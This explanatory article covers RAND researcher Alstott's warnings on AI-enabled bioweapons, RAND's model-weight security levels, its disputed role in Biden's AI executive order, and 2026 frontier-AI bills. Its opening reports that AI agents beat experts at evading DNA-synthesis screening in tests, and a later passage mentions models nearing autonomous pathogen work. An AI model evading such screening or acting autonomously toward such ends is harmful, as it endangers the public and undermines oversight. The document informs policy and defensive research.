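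AI helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. In a study of 57 novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. It also reports that AI agents beat the median expert at evading DNA-synthesis screening in tests. This makes it more important to update screening continuously, as Alstott proposed.

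Some RAND researchers do not share the conclusion of the 2024 experiment. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, judge that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They reason from examples of what models can do, while the two experiments measured what people achieved using models.

AI developers have also become more concerned. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, but it applied safeguards for both, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. In 2025 it had activated stricter safeguards for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, while unsure whether it had crossed the relevant threshold,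 gentic.news reported.

A model meets the higher threshold if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 could not, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, noted how much that judgment depended on evaluations by people. Anthropic was unsure how much even a less capable model, Sonnet 5, might speed up work by people who already had expertise.

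These are a company's judgments about risk, and no trial has shown novices making a weapon with AI. Another developer, Reflection, ran a small trial before releasing its Beam model, comparing plans by novices who used Beam with plans by novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and that its results were not statistically significant. The trial was also narrower than RAND's, because it measured what Beam added beyond another AI model, not beyond the internet.

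Alstott's statement about the models of 2023 therefore went further than the evidence available then or soon afterward. His prediction that the knowledge barrier would keep falling has held up better, at least for work on a computer.

### The 2024 panel and later appearances

In early 2024 Alstott joined four RAND colleagues on a panel about whether AI is an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. He and Benjamin Boudreaux thought AI threatened humanity's future, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not see an irreversible threat, and Edward Geist was unsure.

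In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Alstott said that the return of smallpox kept him up at night and that AI "could close the knowledge gap" for people who wanted to start a pandemic. His statement about AI was more guarded than his claim to the Senate about what models could already do. Boudreaux instead expected a slow catastrophe in which institutions decay and people lose control over their lives.

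Kalra worried more about climate change, nuclear war and inequality than about AI itself, and argued that humanity has a long record of surviving hardship. Welburn's worst case was that wealth and power would become more concentrated, though he expected society to adapt. Geist feared that AI would amplify human stupidity, with machines doing what people ask for even when they should have asked for something else. All five wanted independent research on the risks.

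Alstott also told the panel that "the same story repeats" with chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. For nuclear weapons, this is in tension with his earlier Senate testimony that an attacker who knows how to build a bomb still has to obtain the material.

RAND researchers later examined extinction in more detail. They found that AI could conceivably cause it but only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics were a more plausible route than nuclear war or climate change, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported in 2025. The findings support Alstott's focus on biology but not a belief that extinction is likely. He had asked the Senate to prevent a smaller catastrophe, an attack that could kill millions without threatening the species. A RAND report of August 2026 proposed nine ways to reduce the danger of AI-enabled bioweapons and called that danger potentially catastrophic but manageable,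 according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

In May 2025 Alstott spoke at Harvard with three RAND colleagues about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In its announcement, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the Berkman Klein Center called AGI's emergence plausible but its timing and consequences highly uncertain. One of the colleagues, Jim Mitre, had testified to the Senate under the same title that March. Mitre (2025) opened by describing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers, which he said could upset the balance between cyber attack and defense.

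## RAND leadership and the dispute over its influence

In 2025, Mitre and Joel Predd, a RAND engineer, wrote the paper that was presented at the Harvard event. Alstott helped present it but did not write it. The five problems it describes are "wonder weapons" that give one country a decisive advantage, wider shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. The third was Alstott's main worry in his Senate testimony.

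### TASP and its successor

TASP worked on "technology competition and risks", according to Alstott's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. Its researchers studied how technologies with both civilian and dangerous uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change competition and threats between countries. TASP and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, were the first two centers in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division.

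The evidence of TASP's growth is indirect. By May 2025 it had an associate director for analysis, Casey Dugan, who had managed a research team at IBM. It was also recruiting scientists for fixed terms. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, a job advertisement, lists the White House and the EU and UK governments among the users of its research and mentions alumni who went on to the NSC and the Commerce Department. Because the advertisement is meant to attract applicants, it is weak evidence of influence.

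On October 1, 2025, TASP and the Meselson Center merged into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), according to a RAND newsletter. CAST's founding director is Sella Nevo, who previously led a Google team that used machine learning for flood forecasting and other humanitarian work. RAND's *Staff* lists eight leaders of CAST, and Alstott is not one of them. His latest dated biography, which the Berkman Klein Center posted for the Harvard event, predates the merger, so his post in late 2026 is unclear. He may still work at RAND in a role outside CAST's leadership.

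The division above CAST also got a new director. Mitre, its first director, became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026, according to RAND (2026). Matan Chorev succeeded him at the division in March, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

According to RAND, CAST's researchers initiate much of their own work, and donors pay for it. Their subjects include AI security, the electricity AI needs, and the use of computing power as a tool of AI policy. Some of the work bears directly on Alstott's warnings to the Senate. For an index of AI tools for biology, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reviewed more than 1,100 public tools and analyzed 57 of the most advanced. They put 13 in the highest category of concern. Many of the riskiest tools were fully open source, so nobody can recall them.

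CAST also tests frontier models for biological risk with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said that models could now design and make products of potential concern without human help, using remotely operated laboratories. He added that they were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. This danger differs from the one in the laboratory trial of novices because no skilled person has to do the lab work.

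### Protecting model weights

Alstott and Nevo had worked together before the merger. They wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) with Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. It was a Meselson Center project funded by gifts to RAND. Matheny co-authored an interim version from 2023. Protecting models from theft, the subject of the report, was the second recommendation in Alstott's testimony.

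Training a frontier model takes data, expertise and money, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. Someone who steals the weights skips all of this. Nevo and colleagues estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

They interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 people then working at frontier AI companies. From the interviews and published sources, they listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against real organizations. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. For each method and class, the experts estimated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company.

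Those estimates helped determine the security level at which each defense is introduced. If a method scores 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker but 3 for the fourth, the defense against it is introduced at the fourth level. Eight of the 38 methods are feasible only for the two strongest classes. A company that plans only for ordinary criminals could overlook them. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

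| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
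| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The scores understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The experts also know only about attacks that somebody has discovered, and several said that most state operations they knew of had never become public.

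Nevo and colleagues recommended that companies first gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, then reduce the number of people with access, make the software that handles the weights resistant to copying, guard against insiders, and pay skilled outsiders to test the defenses. They also urged wider use of confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a computer is processing it. Extra spending in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, because even excellent software security does not protect a poorly guarded second copy.

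The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought that SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state. Some wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting output speed to slow the theft of frontier models, which can take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, transferring a single terabyte would take nearly 12 days, and a security team might notice in that time. Skeptics replied that such limits would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

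In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. By July 2026, according to RAND, many frontier labs were using the standard that Nevo's work had set. RAND was praising its own research, however, and did not say which of the five levels any lab had reached, and a lab can use the standard while still being at a low level. Nevo also said at that time that CAST had advised the US government and frontier labs on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, which suggests that SL5 was still a goal.

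*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the five-level approach to the methods and know-how that improve models. An employee can pass on some of these insights in a short conversation, so protecting the computers is not enough, and even a lab at SL5 could lose its most valuable ideas. The main remedy proposed is to divide knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel. Nevo, but not Alstott, was a co-author.

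### Who wrote the executive order?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In mid-December, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in it. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the report in a letter to Matheny. According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's "senior information scientist" and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, on safety and security. Cruz did not name the scientist in that passage, but it was very probably Alstott, who held that title and took part in the RAND panel that Cruz cited in the footnote.

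Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. Spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

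RAND may have conceded more than it seems to in describing its role. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that a think tank is giving technical assistance when it helps officials write up their own priorities, but is an "influence operation" when it proposes the key provisions itself. On this view, initial recommendations matter more than drafts. But outside experts often bring proposals to officials, who are free to reject them. Without the drafts or the officials' accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much the White House took from RAND and how much it had already decided.

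The dispute was also about money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for AI and biosecurity work, according to DailyAI, while Cruz put the figure at $16 million. Neither broke it down by center, so TASP's share is unknown. Cruz also pointed out that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had until recently been on OpenAI's board. He argued that the order would protect powerful AI companies from competition.

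Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Cruz was therefore wrong to call it the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. It did have a financial link to one of them, because Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred that stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving the same year. The Washington Examiner also noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a shared view does not prove that the donor dictated it. The funding can still amplify that view in Washington.

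The charge that the order protected large companies is only partly convincing. The order's reporting duties fell on the developers of the largest models, who were mostly the companies that Cruz thought would benefit. But established companies can more easily afford compliance, so the same duties could burden a smaller rival more if it reached the threshold later. The order only called for a consultation and a report on models with public weights, which large developers might have wanted restricted.

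### Testing the claim about six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The text of Section 4 in the Federal Register (2023) supports a weaker claim. In the order of his testimony, the six compare as follows:

1. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and total power. Alstott had also wanted a duty to secure the clusters, which Section 4 lacked. The Commerce Department was to propose identity checks and reports on customers, but only for foreign customers of US cloud companies.
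2. Developers had to tell the government how they protected their model weights, but Section 4 set no standard of protection that they had to meet. The threshold was Alstott's 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
3. Developers had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They could run the tests themselves. Alstott had wanted an independent assessor and a way to hold back an unsafe model.
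4. Section 4 created no safe harbor for sharing safety problems. Its nearest equivalent was an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure.
5. The White House was to design a framework for gene synthesis companies that included checks on customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would require the researchers they support to buy from companies that followed it. Companies could still decline to follow it if they were willing to lose those sales.
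6. The same framework covered screening of the genetic sequences themselves, with regular stress tests. It had no minimum length such as Alstott's 50 base pairs, and it too depended on funding conditions.

Five of the six subjects therefore appear in Section 4, but none of the recommendations appears in full. The biggest gap is in the third, because Section 4 gave the government no power to delay or block a model. It used the Defense Production Act, an existing law, to demand information, and it called for recommendations from the Department of Homeland Security on regulating the training and release of models that might help someone make weapons. A president could not use an order alone to create the authority that Alstott had said Congress could assign.

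The cluster threshold was also much looser than his. Section 4 covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second for each chip, that is

10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips,

ten times the 10,000 that Alstott suggested. The order did not fix the precision of the arithmetic, and leading chips of 2023 could do less precise operations about twice as fast, so the real number might have been closer to 50,000. That is still five times his figure.

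The difference mattered because a developer could train a very large model without a reportable cluster. For example, 40,000 chips running at 40% of their capacity perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 72 days. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have had no separate hardware report to help it catch a company that didn't. Alstott's lower threshold would have required such a report.

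Even a close match between Alstott's testimony and the order would not show who influenced whom. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House when he testified, both may reflect the same work. Other ideas predated both; the order directed officials to draw on existing government guidance when they designed the gene synthesis framework, for example. The shared figure of 10^26 is more distinctive and is consistent with Politico's account, but the match could also arise if several advisers had discussed the same round number.

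### The repeal and the bills of 2026

In April 2024, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra of RAND warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider permanent laws. Cruz quoted the passage in his letter as evidence of RAND's agenda. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirements after less than 15 months.

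Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. All three provide for evaluations and, unlike the order, would let the government block dangerous models. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, one of several locations Alstott had suggested. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Alstott's comparison with rocket launches, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

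The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It also goes beyond Alstott's 2023 list by making developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others and by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Many people besides Alstott have called for testing models before release and for the power to block a release, so the resemblance is not evidence that he shaped the bills. As of December 4, none of the three bills was law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
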